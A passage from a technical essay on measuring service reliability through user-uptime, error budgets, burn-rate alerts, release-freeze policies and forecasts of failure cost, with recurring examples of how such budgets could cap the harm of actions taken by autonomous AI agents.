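Hauer and colleagues write that user-uptime matches what users perceive even when they give up and come back hours later. Their cutoff weakens that match, as it did for Chloe. If the whole example service goes down for three hours, it loses 18 million user-minutes, more than four times the monthly budget. But if everyone keeps trying for ten minutes and then gives up until the service is back, the log shows only 1 million, or 23% of the budget.

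A single long outage can differ greatly from ordinary traffic, so the finding that other cutoffs barely change the results doesn't settle this question. An operator could instead use activity at the same hour in earlier weeks to estimate how many people would have been active during the outage, much as the FCC lets phone companies do when they can't count blocked calls. The estimate would cover people who might have used the service as well as those who tried.

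#### Failures that never reach the server

Google's published results leave out problems with users' devices and mobile networks. At Pinterest, the image-sharing site, failures outside the main servers turned out to matter most. In the conference talk *User Uptime in Practice*, Mukherji (2021) explains that Pinterest adopted user-uptime because the success ratio it had relied on represented the product's quality poorly.

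Pinterest's first version used only requests to its main servers. Engineers then added crashes of the mobile app, web pages that failed to display, and faults in the systems that direct traffic to its servers. Mukherji reports that client-side failures (those on users' phones and in their browsers) made up most of the downtime, so server logs alone would have missed most of it.

Outside reports can alert an operator to a failure missing from its logs, though they don't give the number of people affected. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) collects failure reports from both users and operators of cloud services, websites and online games, because relying on either group alone introduces bias.

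### Deciding what counts, and waiting for the figure

Google needed about a year to introduce windowed user-uptime across G Suite. Engineers had to convert logs from different applications into one format, but they spent most of the year deciding which operations to include and whether users could notice a failure in each. They chose a strict standard, under which an operation counts as failed if a user might notice anything, even a delayed notification.

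That decision is hard because a service can be partly usable. *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures* (Mogul, Isaacs and Welch, 2017) gives the example of travellers who can check a flight but can't change their booking. User-uptime handles such cases awkwardly. If Ana can read her mail but not open attachments, her requests alternate between success and failure, and her downtime depends on how often she tries each. Google can calculate user-uptime separately for each type of operation, but it then has to store a count for each.

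The figure is also delayed, because the latest gap can't be labeled until the user makes another request or the cutoff passes. A count for Gmail therefore stays provisional for up to 30 minutes. Pinterest waited a day, partly because a phone sends a crash report only after the user restarts the app. Its staff also corrected the figures by hand before sharing them widely, to allow for kinds of error the system didn't yet include and for outages at other companies.

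Mogul and colleagues recommend separate measures for running a service and for judging it. Operators deciding whether to act now need a measure they can compute quickly and with little computation, while one that customers can rely on may take longer. User-uptime is suited to judging a service. An agent that caused a total outage would exceed the suggested one-percent limit in 26 seconds, so stopping it in time requires a faster measure, such as the error rate.

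### Who uses it

Google hasn't put user-uptime into its contracts. The service agreement for Workspace (formerly G Suite) still counts a minute as downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail (Google, 2025). Hauer and colleagues had criticised that threshold because it counts a minute with 5.1% errors the same as one with 99%.

In its contracts for email, file storage and several other products, Microsoft (2025) calculates lost user-minutes by multiplying the length of each incident by the number of users it affects. It subtracts these from the total user-minutes in the month and divides the result by that total. A customer whose figure falls below 99.9% can claim back a quarter of the monthly fee. But the calculation starts from incidents rather than request logs, and a customer who makes a claim has to supply the number of affected users.

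An article on Petri, a technology site, complained that an earlier version of this contract used the phrase "number of users" 38 times without any rule for counting those affected. Microsoft also counted downtime only from when it accepted that an incident was real, so users' first minutes without service were left out. But it included time outside working hours, when many users would not have noticed an outage.

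The published results can still show a large change. *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* (Redmond, 2026) reports uptime of 99.526% for the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since Redmond's records began in 2013. If every user's minutes count equally, that is about ten hours without service per user.

Slack measures its internal reliability mainly by the share of requests that succeed. In *Service Delivery Index*, its engineers admit that some problems seriously affected particular users without moving the overall figure. They responded by calculating separate figures for the largest customers and giving important operations more weight. These changes help big companies more than they help a small team with an unusual problem. User-uptime would at least count that team's failures person by person.

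In a later programme to make software releases safer, described in *Deploy Safety*, Slack counts hours of customer impact instead. Engineers have to pick out the relevant medium-severity incidents, because Slack sets severity during an incident and often learns the final impact only from careful analysis afterwards. Customers also told Slack that they treat an interruption of up to about ten minutes as a "blip" and find longer ones more disruptive, a difference that even a perfect log of user-minutes would not show.

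#### When the users are programs

User-uptime counts each account as one person, which is inaccurate when programs send most of the requests. A company's assistant that works for 5,000 employees through one account counts as one user, while a person running 50 agents with an account each counts as 50. A program that sends a request every second will detect an outage almost at once, but the log won't show whether anyone was waiting for the result.

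DigitalOcean, which rents out computing power, used to count minutes of declared incidents. This treated a partial fault as a total outage and ignored anything too minor to declare. After reviewing its figures in early 2025, the company changed its measure, though not to user-uptime. It now uses the success ratio for products that answer requests. For products that customers need to have running, such as virtual machines, it counts *resource minutes*, where one resource minute is one resource available for one minute. The new framework also covers AI agents and AI models that customers run on its machines.

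Counting resource minutes doesn't depend on users sending requests, so the count of lost minutes doesn't fall when users give up. But it gives an idle test machine the same weight as one that runs a hospital's booking system. A customer with 500 machines counts 500 times, however many people depend on them. An operator with mostly automated clients can measure lost machine time quite accurately this way, but needs a separate record of how many people each machine serves to convert it into user-minutes.

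## How a budget is spent, watched and enforced

While a fault is in progress, the engineers on duty watch the error rate and convert it into a speed of spending. The *burn rate* is that speed relative to the one that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period:

burn rate = share of service that is failing ÷ (1 − objective)

share of budget spent = burn rate × time elapsed ÷ length of the period

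If an outage cuts off 1.44% of the example service's users, the burn rate is 1.44% ÷ 0.1% = 14.4. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so one hour at that rate uses 14.4 ÷ 720, or 2%, of the budget. In that hour, 1,440 users lose 60 minutes each, a total of 86,400 user-minutes, which is also 2% of the 4.32 million in the budget.

| Burn rate | Users without service | User-minutes lost per hour | A full budget lasts |
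|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6,000 | 30 days |
| 2 | 200 | 12,000 | 15 days |
| 10 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 3 days |
| 14.4 | 1,440 | 86,400 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 6 million | 43 minutes |

The second formula is accurate only when traffic is steady. In an hour with three times the average traffic, a burn rate of 14.4 uses 6% of the budget instead of 2%.

### Alerts that check two windows

An alert fires when the average error rate over a period of time, called its window, exceeds a threshold. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* examines several designs that use a single window and identifies a fault in each.

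An alert that fires when the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% will detect a total outage in 0.6 seconds. But ten minutes of 0.1% errors uses only 0.02% of the month's budget, so engineers could receive 144 such alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the objective.

An alert with the same threshold but a 36-hour window fires only after the service has spent 5% of its budget. It still catches a total outage in about two minutes. However, the bad minutes stay in the average, so the alert keeps firing for a day and a half after the repair, and engineers may overlook a new fault during that time.

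Some monitoring systems can instead wait to send an alert until errors have persisted for a set time. If the wait is an hour, a total outage uses 139% of the month's budget before the alert goes off. Any brief recovery also resets the wait. With a ten-minute wait, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers the alert, though each failure uses almost 12% of the budget.

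A higher threshold over one hour is better, but it misses any burn rate below the threshold. An alert set at a burn rate of 36 does not fire at a steady 35, which uses up the whole budget in under 21 hours.

Google therefore recommends several thresholds, each with a long and a short window, and an alert fires only when both windows exceed the threshold. Here are its suggested starting values, with the loss on the example service by the time each alert fires:

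| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget spent | User-minutes lost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | 86,400 | Call an engineer at once |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | 216,000 | Call an engineer at once |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | 432,000 | File a ticket for the next working day |

The long window shows that the loss is large enough to matter, and the short window shows that it is still happening. After a repair, the first alert stops within about five minutes instead of an hour. Commercial tools have copied the scheme. Splunk's documentation, *Burn rate alerts*, uses the same threshold of 14.4 and makes the short window one-twelfth of the long one, as Google suggests.

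These alerts are too slow to hold an agent to 1% of the budget. In a total outage, the fastest one fires after 52 seconds, when the example service has already lost 2%. One percent of a 99.9% service's budget is 26 seconds of total outage, the same as a 99.999% service's budget for the whole month. Google warns that many monitoring systems collect data less often than every 26 seconds. Even an alert that goes straight to an automatic repair system may come too late. For 99.999% services, Google advises making a total outage very unlikely by design, for example by releasing each change to 1% of users first. A change that fails completely for those users would then take 43 minutes to use up the month's budget, instead of 26 seconds. A one-percent limit on an agent would likewise have to take effect before the agent acts.

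The suggested values also fail for very lenient objectives. If the objective is only 90%, a total outage has a burn rate of 10, so an alert set at 14.4 can never fire.

### Services with few requests

Suppose a service receives ten requests an hour, or 7,200 in 30 days. An objective of 99.9% permits seven failures in that time. A single failed request raises that hour's error rate to 10%, a burn rate of 100, and uses 13.9% of the 30-day budget. The alert then calls an engineer, though the cause may be one person's dropped connection. Google gives the burn rate in this example as 1,000, but that must be a mistake, since an hour at 1,000 would use 139% of the budget.

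The same instability appears when a company calculates reliability separately for each customer. According to Google, customers who send very few requests tend to show either perfect or very poor availability, depending on whether any of their requests happened to fail.

The remedies all have drawbacks. Engineers can send artificial requests to get more readings, but these hide the fault if they succeed while real users' requests fail. They can pool several related services into one figure, though a small service might then fail completely without changing the total much. They can change the app so that it retries a failed request after a pause, which makes a single failure matter less. Or they can lower the objective to 99%, which permits 72 failures instead of seven, if the people responsible for the product agree that users would be equally happy.

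A percentage cap on an agent makes little sense at this scale. One percent of a seven-failure budget is 0.07 of a request, so the agent couldn't take any action that put even one request at risk. An operator with many small services would have to pool them or set the limit as an absolute number.

### When the budget comes back

A budget set by calendar month resets in full on the first, while a rolling 30-day budget gets back each lost minute 30 days after users lost it.

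Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, point out that a calendar period makes the response to an outage depend on the date. A team that overspends on day 1 can't release anything for the rest of the month, while one that overspends on day 28 may not have to stop at all if its next release was due after the reset.

The reset also gives teams a reason to time risky releases around it. Unused budget expires at midnight on the last day of the month, so a team with some left might as well try its riskiest release that evening, while a team with none can wait until the next morning. If the example service goes down for 43 minutes just before midnight and 43 minutes just after, it meets its objective in both months, although its users have had no service for 86 minutes. A rolling period would count all 86 minutes against a single budget of 43.2 minutes.

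Software can spend a fixed-period budget deliberately. *BACC* (2026) describes a program that decides how many copies of a service to run based on how much of the permitted failure the service has used so far. It runs fewer copies when the remaining budget allows, and adds copies early when failures are using up the budget too fast. This is a sensible way to save machines, as long as the objective reflects what users will tolerate.

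Rolling periods avoid the midnight reset, but recovery can be slow. In an example from Hilton and colleagues, a service is 20 minutes over budget, and the oldest two days in its window contain 15 and 5 lost minutes. The service needs two days to get back to zero, if nothing else goes wrong. Hilton and colleagues suggest waiting until a fifth of the budget is available, so that the next small fault doesn't stop releases again. A single outage that used the whole budget would stop releases for a month, which they admit may be unacceptable in practice.

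A rolling budget can also shrink without any new failures if the service counts requests and traffic falls, as Nobl9 explains. Suppose a service has received 100,000 requests a day for 30 days, with 2,000 failures, all on the last day. Its budget is 3,000 failures, so it has used 67% of the budget. If traffic then halves for 15 days, the 30-day window contains only 2.25 million requests and the budget falls to 2,250 failures. The same 2,000 failures now use 89% of it.

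Google supplements its rolling four-week window with weekly summaries for setting priorities and quarterly reports for planning projects. Calendar quarters match the way companies assign staff to projects, but halfway through a quarter nobody knows how many requests are still to come, so the size of the budget is partly a guess.

### What happens when the budget runs out

An error budget affects people's work only once a company decides what happens when they overspend it. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), written at Google, is a model policy for an imaginary mobile game whose developers update its servers daily and its apps weekly.

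As long as the game meets its objective, releases go ahead as usual. If it has overspent its error budget during the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the game is back within its objective. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for "P0" problems, which are emergencies serious enough for everyone to drop their other work.

Under a second rule, if one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a *postmortem*, a review of what went wrong, and give top priority to at least one task that addresses the root cause. On the example service's 30-day budget, that threshold is 864,000 user-minutes, or 8.6 minutes of total outage. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must put a top-priority item on its plan for the next quarter. Engineers may also cap the share of the budget that a single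 forecast risk can take up, for example at 25%, but the 20% rules apply only to damage already done.

The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what the policy requires. Thurgood adds that the policy is meant to let a team set new features aside when the figures show that reliability matters more, not to punish the team.

The policy controls a team's pace over weeks but doesn't account for the risk of each change. A spelling correction and a risky database migration may both go ahead while budget remains, and both must wait once it runs out. An agent under this policy could risk the entire month's 4.32 million user-minutes on one action, as long as the service was within its objective when the agent began, but couldn't make even a harmless change the day after an overspend.

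Halting releases can also cause failures later. Hilton and colleagues call it a last resort, because developers who keep writing features during a freeze build up a backlog of changes. Google has had unusually many failures in the week after its Black Friday and New Year freezes. Those freezes were meant to protect busy dates, but a backlog would build up the same way during a freeze over an overspent budget. Instead of freezing releases, a company that normally gives reliability work 5% of the time can raise that to 50%. It can also buy spare capacity, if a shortage caused the failures, or appoint someone to investigate the overspend and commit in advance to following the recommendations.

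### Whether teams follow these policies

Recent surveys measure how many teams use objectives and how much pressure they feel to release. They give only indirect evidence about whether teams stop releasing when the budget runs out.

*The SRE Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by the monitoring vendor Catchpoint, found that 41% of respondents often or always felt pressed to put release schedules ahead of reliability. APMdigest, a trade site, reports that more than two-thirds felt this pressure at least some of the time. The sample was small, at 301 people according to Rootly, which sells incident-management software. People who feel this pressure don't always give in to it, but fewer should feel it if managers reliably enforce a rule on when to stop releasing.

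Reports appear to conflict on how many teams use service objectives. theCUBE Research (2025), in a report distributed by the monitoring vendor Chronosphere, calls tracking them "almost universal". In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), only 24% of respondents said their teams used objectives or error budgets to detect or mitigate slow performance, while 67% used dashboards or alerts. According to Business Wire, 418 people answered Catchpoint's survey in July and August 2025.

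Both could be right, since a team can display a number on a screen without acting on it. The wording of Catchpoint's question may also have lowered its figure. The question asked specifically about slow performance, and a team whose alerts use burn rates might well have ticked only "dashboards or alerts".

*SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020), a joint project of Google and the publisher O'Reilly, surveyed 572 people in the industry. Of those who used objectives and answered the question, 90% said they took some action after missing one, and 73% took internal action that wasn't disciplinary. This isn't necessarily evidence of strong compliance, because internal action could mean anything from a month without releases to a short meeting. Only 12% said that exceeding the error budget prompted them to review their objectives.

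The few first-hand accounts are more revealing. In *SLOs are not just about error budgets*, an engineer at the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, writing as gouthamve, says he never wondered how much budget his team had left. The team didn't slow its deployments when only 10% remained. It would have kept releasing even if an incident on the first of the month had used 95% of the budget, but three outages in a week would certainly have slowed it down. Department heads who saw a draft objected that they do delay releases when a public service has nearly used up its budget, because breaching a customer's contract costs the company money.

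For *Notes on Service Level Objectives*, Mustin heard from about a dozen people, mostly senior engineers at companies of various sizes. Their most common complaint was that the company adopted objectives and nobody cared, especially the product owners who decide between features and reliability. Most thought the effort brought an SRE team little return, with exceptions mainly for products with customer contracts. An error budget should encourage teams with plenty left to take more risks, but some respondents said these teams rarely did and preferred to keep a good record. The respondents were Mustin's own contacts, so their answers can't show how common any of this is.

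The alerts have a better record than the freezes. Before Grafana Labs adopted alerts based on objectives, its metrics team received calls every few days, sometimes several in one day, often for problems that had gone away before anyone could open a laptop. Afterwards, the same type of alert went off every few weeks and usually pointed to a fault that engineers could fix. This account comes from a single company that also sells tools for the practice, but the improvement is large and has an obvious cause. gouthamve thinks talk of freezes puts teams off, because they won't commit to a number if they fear the consequences of missing it.

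### Overrides, looser targets and other teams' failures

The accounts from Grafana Labs and Mustin support the complaint that an error budget is only advice, since managers can ignore it whenever a release matters enough. Google replies that the product manager, the developers and the SRE team must all approve the policy before it takes effect. If they then refuse to apply it, they have to renegotiate the policy or the objective.

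Hilton and colleagues also suggest giving product managers a few "silver bullets", each of which lets one critical feature through a freeze. Using one counts as a failure and requires a postmortem. This makes exceptions visible and somewhat burdensome, which is better than pretending they never happen. The system still depends on an executive who will refuse further requests once the silver bullets run out, and the surveys suggest that many companies lack such an executive.

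Managers can also get around a freeze by loosening the objective. Moving from 99.9% to 99.5% raises the example service's monthly budget from 43 minutes to 216, enough to bring most overspent months within budget. Hilton and colleagues accept such a change if the company has evidence that users don't mind, such as a finding that overspending the budget by half costs only 1% of revenue, less than the engineering work needed to meet the old target. They warn against raising the budget by 50% every period on the grounds that "users don't really care"; six such increases would raise it from 43 minutes to more than eight hours.

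Google compares budget losses with customers' complaints to check whether an objective is right. In its chart, days with more support tickets tend to have larger budget losses, apart from two outliers. On one day the service lost 10% of its budget but drew only five tickets, and on another it lost nothing but drew 40. The first day might justify a looser objective. The second suggests that the indicator missed something users cared about, a problem that a looser objective would make worse. Google advises loosening an objective if the service misses it but customers are happy, and tightening it if the service meets it but customers are unhappy.

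If a cloud provider's hardware fails, the developers who depend on it may lose their whole budget without having done anything wrong. The outage should still count toward the total, because the budget is meant to measure the service users lost. Thurgood's policy halts releases based on the total alone, whatever the cause, but considers the cause when deciding who has to respond. The team may keep developing features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, or another team's service, provided that the other team has frozen its own releases to fix it. If the postmortem finds that the game could have relied less heavily on the failed service, the game's team must work on reliability instead.

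This seems fair for a team that could have prepared for the failure, for example by arranging to switch to another region. It is harsher on a small team that depends on a platform it can't influence. Hilton and colleagues advise such a team to show the platform's owners its measurements and ask whether the objective is realistic on that platform. The team may then have a good reason to loosen its objective.

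Agents make attribution harder because one agent may work on systems that several teams share. Suppose an agent restarts a database behind ten services and all ten go down for five minutes. Each team correctly records a loss against its own budget, but a person using three of the services appears in three records. Adding the ten losses would overstate the number of people affected, while counting only the database team's loss could leave out nearly everyone. To attribute the correct loss to the agent, the operator has to count each affected person once across all ten services.

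## Forecasting the cost of a failure before it happens

A burn rate measures how quickly a failure is using up the error budget while it is happening. Brown's team at Google wanted to estimate the loss before a failure happened, so that companies could see which risks to fix first. The team reviews the reliability of applications that customers run on Google's cloud, and one review may find between five and 50 risks.

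At first the team sorted these risks into a *risk matrix*, a grid that plots frequency, from rare to frequent, against damage, from minimal to catastrophic. Customers found it easy to understand, but it was bad at ranking risks. Most of them landed in the same cell, "common" and "damaging". The right cell also depended on the service's objective, since dropping traffic for a few minutes at each release is catastrophic for a 99.99% service but much less serious for a 99% one. And the team couldn't tell from the grid whether a rare catastrophe should rank above or below a frequent nuisance.

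The team replaced it with a forecast of how much error budget each risk will use in a year:

expected bad minutes a year = (time to detect + time to repair) × (365.25 ÷ days between failures) × share of users affected

The *time to detect* runs from the start of a failure until a person or system that can fix it detects it. The *time to repair* runs from detection until users have service again. The *days between failures* run from the start of one failure to the start of the next, because modern services can fail in several overlapping ways (Taylor, 2019, *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*).

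Brown gives five examples:

| Risk | Detect (min) | Repair (min) | Users affected | Days between failures | Bad minutes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload slows 15% of requests at the daily peak | 0 | 60 | 15% | 1 | 3,287 |
| Physical failure of the hosting site | 5 | 720 | 100% | 1,095 | 242 |
| Operator accidentally deletes the database | 5 | 480 | 100% | 1,460 | 121 |
| New release breaks an uncommon type of request | 1,440 | 30 | 2% | 90 | 119 |
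| Weekly restart drops requests in progress | 0 | 1 | 100% | 7 | 52 |

An operator deletes the database about once in four years, and restoring it from a backup takes eight hours:

(5 + 480) × (365.25 ÷ 1,460) × 100% = 485 × 0.25 = 121 bad minutes a year

The overload lasts only an hour and affects far fewer people, but it happens every day:

(0 + 60) × (365.25 ÷ 1) × 15% = 60 × 365.25 × 0.15 = 3,287 bad minutes a year

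So the overload does 27 times as much harm as the deletion. This calculation counts slow requests as failures, so it holds only if the service's indicator does too.

### A limit of 25% for each risk

The team typically allows a single risk to use at most 25% of the year's error budget and marks anything above that in red. With an objective of 99.9%, the budget is 526 minutes a year and the limit for each risk is 131 minutes. The overload and the site failure exceed this limit, but the other three risks do not. With an objective of 99.99%, the limit is 13.1 minutes and all five risks exceed it, including the weekly restart, which uses only one minute of the budget each time.

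A limit on each risk doesn't keep the total within budget. If engineers eliminated the overload, the other four risks would still add up to 535 minutes, slightly more than a 99.9% service may lose. The team therefore uses two more colours. Green risks are small and fit within the budget together. Amber risks use a lot of it, and a company can accept some of them if it makes room by fixing green ones.

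Brown advises against fixing the problems in ranked order, because the list doesn't include the cost of each repair. Spending an afternoon on the weekly restarts might be a better investment than building a second data centre.

### Expected cost and the cost of one event

The database deletion is within the 25% limit for a 99.9% service because its expected downtime is 121 minutes a year and the limit is 131. It is within the limit even though the deletion, if it happens, would use 485 minutes, or 92% of the annual budget.

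| Risk | Bad minutes each time | One event, share of annual budget | Expected share of annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily overload | 9 | 1.7% | 625% |
| Site failure | 725 | 138% | 46% |
| Database deletion | 485 | 92% | 23% |
| Faulty release | 29 | 5.6% | 23% |
| Weekly restart | 1 | 0.2% | 10% |

The deletion and the faulty release have almost the same expected loss in user-minutes, but users would experience them very differently. The faulty release uses a small part of the budget about four times a year. If deletions occur at random at the assumed rate, 78% of years have none, and in the rest they use nearly all of the year's budget or more. On the example service, one deletion would use up 48.5 million user-minutes, more than eleven monthly budgets, even if the backup works.

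Brown describes a red risk as one that can seriously damage reliability in a single event, but the calculation doesn't test for that. It marks the overload red, though one day of overload uses 1.7% of the annual budget, and it doesn't mark the deletion red.

Expected cost is the right figure for a company comparing many risks over several years, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. It is a poor guide to how much damage a single event can do, so an operator who also cares about that has to calculate it separately.

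### One proposed action

To estimate the cost of a single action, such as a restart or a change of configuration, replace the frequency of failure with the chance that this action fails:

cost if it fails = (time to detect + time to repair) × share of users affected × active users

expected cost = chance of failure × cost if it fails

Suppose an agent wants to restart a server that handles 2% of the example service's users. One such restart in 200 fails, and a failure takes five minutes to notice and 15 to repair. If the restart fails, 2,000 people lose service for 20 minutes each, or 40,000 user-minutes in total. The expected loss per restart is 40,000 divided by 200, or 200 user-minutes.

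Now suppose the agent plans to edit the main database's settings, and one edit in 10,000 destroys the database, with the same 485-minute recovery as before. The expected harm is 4,850 user-minutes, but a failure would cause 48.5 million. Both the edit and the restart have an expected harm well below the one-percent limit of 43,200 user-minutes, but only the restart would stay below it after a failure.

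The risk also depends on how often an agent repeats an action. If each database edit independently had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the database, an agent making 30 edits a day would have about a two-in-three chance of destroying it within a year. An agent that repeats the same mistake could do more harm.

### How rough the inputs are

Brown warns that the results look more precise than they are. Some inputs are averages of past incidents, but most are guesses, and the advice is to aim for values within an order of magnitude of the truth. If the interval between deletions is wrong by a factor of ten, deletions could cause anywhere from 12 to 1,213 bad minutes a year. They stay within the 25% limit only if they happen less often than about every 1,350 days, which is too close to the assumed 1,460 for anyone to tell the two apart. The overload's rank as the largest risk is more certain,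 because it accounts for almost 14 times as many bad minutes as the next risk.

Sachto (2022), in *Are your SLOs realistic?*, suggests starting from the past year's outages and revising the estimates after each new one. The method also accounts for weaknesses that make many risks worse at once, such as noisy alerts, which might add 30 minutes to the time to detect. For the database deletion, that raises the yearly estimate from 121 to 129 minutes. The extra time applies only to failures that last until someone acts. Adding it to every row of the spreadsheet would also raise the estimate for the weekly restart from 52 to 1,618 minutes, although a restart is over in a minute whether or not anybody notices it.

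Sachto also tells teams not to spend long on failures expected less than once every couple of years. That saves time in a meeting about average budget use, but it would cut short the discussion of the two risks in the table that can use up most of a year's budget in a single incident.

### Predicting whether a change will fail

The chance of failure should be the easiest input to estimate from data, because companies have records of thousands of past changes, but recent results vary widely.

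*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) studied 175,000 changes at the bank ING, of which about 2.4% caused a high-priority incident. The bank's existing tool gives each change a risk score based on fixed rules. Its *precision*, the share of flagged changes that caused an incident, was 0.04, so 24 of every 25 warnings were false. The chance that a harmful change scored higher than a harmless one was 0.55, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

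Three machine-learning models ranked changes somewhat better, scoring 0.60 to 0.71, but their precision was only 0.02 to 0.05, compared with about 0.024 for flagging changes at random. Kapel and colleagues put more emphasis on a "weighted recall" of up to 0.93, but their formula essentially gives the share of all changes that a model classifies correctly. A model that called every change safe would score about 0.98, or somewhat less with the extra weight they give to severe incidents.

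*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports much better figures for Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video. It examined 2,980 code changes, of which 149 had led to an incident serious enough for a formal review. The best model had a precision of 0.926 and a recall of 0.788, meaning that it caught 79% of the harmful changes. In 1,000 changes with 50 harmful ones, it would flag about 43, of which about 39 would be harmful, and miss 11.

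Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general language model from 2025, also judged the changes after seeing six labelled examples. It caught almost as many harmful changes but would have flagged about 248 of every 1,000 changes. It did better than its predecessor, so newer models may do better still. For an agent that rates its own changes, the 11 missed changes are a greater concern than the nuisance of having a quarter of its work marked as dangerous.

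Part of the gap between ING's results and Prime Video's may come from the data. The Prime Video model used measurements of the code itself, and code complexity predicted trouble much better than the number of lines changed. ING's models used descriptions and other details from change tickets, for work that included patching servers and renewing certificates. The tests also differed. ING trained its models on eight months of changes and tested them on later ones, as a real forecast requires. Kurup and colleagues split their Prime Video changes into training and test sets without regard to date, so a model could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on. They have not yet tried it during live events, and on public data from 14 open-source projects, the same method's precision fell to 0.689. ING's test was harder, and its results are probably closer to what an operator should expect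 at first.

According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), Meta now uses a predicted risk score to decide which code changes may go through automated review and into the codebase, and each part of the company sets its own threshold. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company with tens of thousands of proposed changes a day. The company used to forbid all changes during the holiday season, but now adapts its risk management to each change.

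These risk scores estimate only the chance that an action will fail, which affects its expected harm. The harm from a failure doesn't depend on that chance, so a limit on that harm would still work with a poor risk score. The limit would need good estimates of how many users a failure would affect and for how long.

### Predicting what a failure will reach

Engineers usually estimate how far a failure would spread by using a dependency graph, a map of which services rely on which others. But a service may tolerate a change that the graph marks as dangerous, or fail because of a dependency that the graph leaves out.

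Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, measured how often this happens. They selected the most informative of thousands of candidate changes, executed them, recorded which components broke, and trained a small language model on the results. They scored predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when every prediction is right. On simulated systems the model had not seen, following the graph scored 0.431 and the trained model scored 0.571.

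On real software libraries, an agent named only 28% of the affected components before training and 50% afterwards. Failures that spread through connections missing from the graph were harder to predict, with an F1 of 0.198 for the trained model and 0.137 for the graph. Su and colleagues also found that when checks take little effort, testing every dependent component can work better than following a plan based on the forecasts. Even with a perfect list of affected components, the operator would still have to work out how many users each one serves.

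Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tried to predict reach for the kind of action an agent takes during an outage. Their system simulates a proposed repair on a simplified copy of the service and computes its *blast radius*, meaning everything the repair could harm:

blast radius = sum, over every service within three steps of the target, of share of traffic × chance of degradation

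The "chance" is the fraction of a simulated minute in which the service is too slow or returns too many errors. A disruption that is certain to happen but lasts six seconds therefore counts as a 10% chance. The score does not include how long the damage lasts after that minute.

The researchers injected five kinds of fault into a test application, 100 times each. When a language model carried out its repairs without any check, 25.6% of the services that had been healthy got worse. Hand-written repair rules were not much safer, at 19.8%. With simulation and human review of the riskier repairs, the figure fell to 5.2%. Part of this large reduction may come from doing less automatically, since the system passed 35% of the actions to people. Cai and colleagues don't compare each predicted blast radius with the damage that followed. Their method also assumes a complete dependency graph, an assumption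 that failed often in the tests on real libraries.

#### Shared dependencies and cascades

A list of separate risks also hides their shared causes. *Assess and Summarize* (2023), a study of more than 6,000 outages at Microsoft, found that each had on average about nine linked incidents with the same root cause, and a quarter had more than ten. When several teams share a database, they can count one failure many times in their forecasts, just as they can in their loss records. Someone who treats those forecasts as independent will expect many small losses rather than a rare, very large one.

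Large failures may also take longer to repair, in which case multiplying average reach by average duration underestimates the harm. Suppose nine failures in ten affect 1% of users for ten minutes, and the tenth affects everyone for 200 minutes. The average duration is 29 minutes and the average reach is 10.9%, which gives 3.2 bad minutes per failure, but the true average is 20. An operator can avoid this error by multiplying reach by duration for each past failure and then averaging the results.

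Cascading failures are the hardest to forecast because the damage can outlast its cause. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes *metastable failures*, in which a temporary fault ends but its effects continue. Retry storms are a common form. Metastable failures are rare, but they cause a surprising number of widely reported cloud outages.

Suppose a service can answer 1,500 requests a second and normally receives 1,000. It stops for one minute, and every app retries each failed request twice, so demand rises to 3,000. When the service restarts, it has a long queue, and its answers arrive after the apps have stopped waiting. The apps treat those requests as failed and retry them, which keeps demand at 3,000. The service is working at full capacity without helping anyone, and may continue like that until an engineer blocks some of the traffic. A forecast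 that counts only the one-minute restart could underestimate the outage by hours.

Each part of this example works on its own. Retrying helps when a single request gets lost, and a queue helps with a short burst. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to such cycles, in which parts that are stable in isolation destabilise each other. The paper proposes a method for predicting these failures and applies it to three cases. So an operator can look for the cycles in advance, but testing each part separately won't reveal them.

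### Predicting how long it will last

Most outages are short and a few are extremely long, so the average describes neither. In *Quantifying the resilience benefits of undergrounding a circuit with utility data* (2026), for example, the most likely length of a power outage on overhead lines was 82 minutes, but the average was 336 minutes and the longest lasted almost 11 days.

Software outages look similar. *Measuring Incident Duration* uses a Google report's figures for one company, where half of the incidents ended within 67 minutes and 95% within 528. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the durations form a bell curve, fits these figures closely. In the slightly rounded version used in the analysis, the average is 153 minutes, more than twice the median, and the longest 10% of incidents account for about half of the lost time.

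The choice of duration therefore matters a great deal to a forecast. Here is a failure that cuts off 1% of the example service's users, with four durations from the same curve:

| Duration used | Minutes | User-minutes | Share of monthly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70 | 70,000 | 1.6% |
| Average | 153 | 153,000 | 3.5% |
| Longer than 95% of incidents | 548 | 548,000 | 12.7% |
| Longer than 99% of incidents | 1,284 | 1.28 million | 30% |

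A failure of median duration stays within a limit of 43,200 user-minutes if it affects no more than 617 people. For 99% of failures to stay within that limit, each can affect no more than 33 people.

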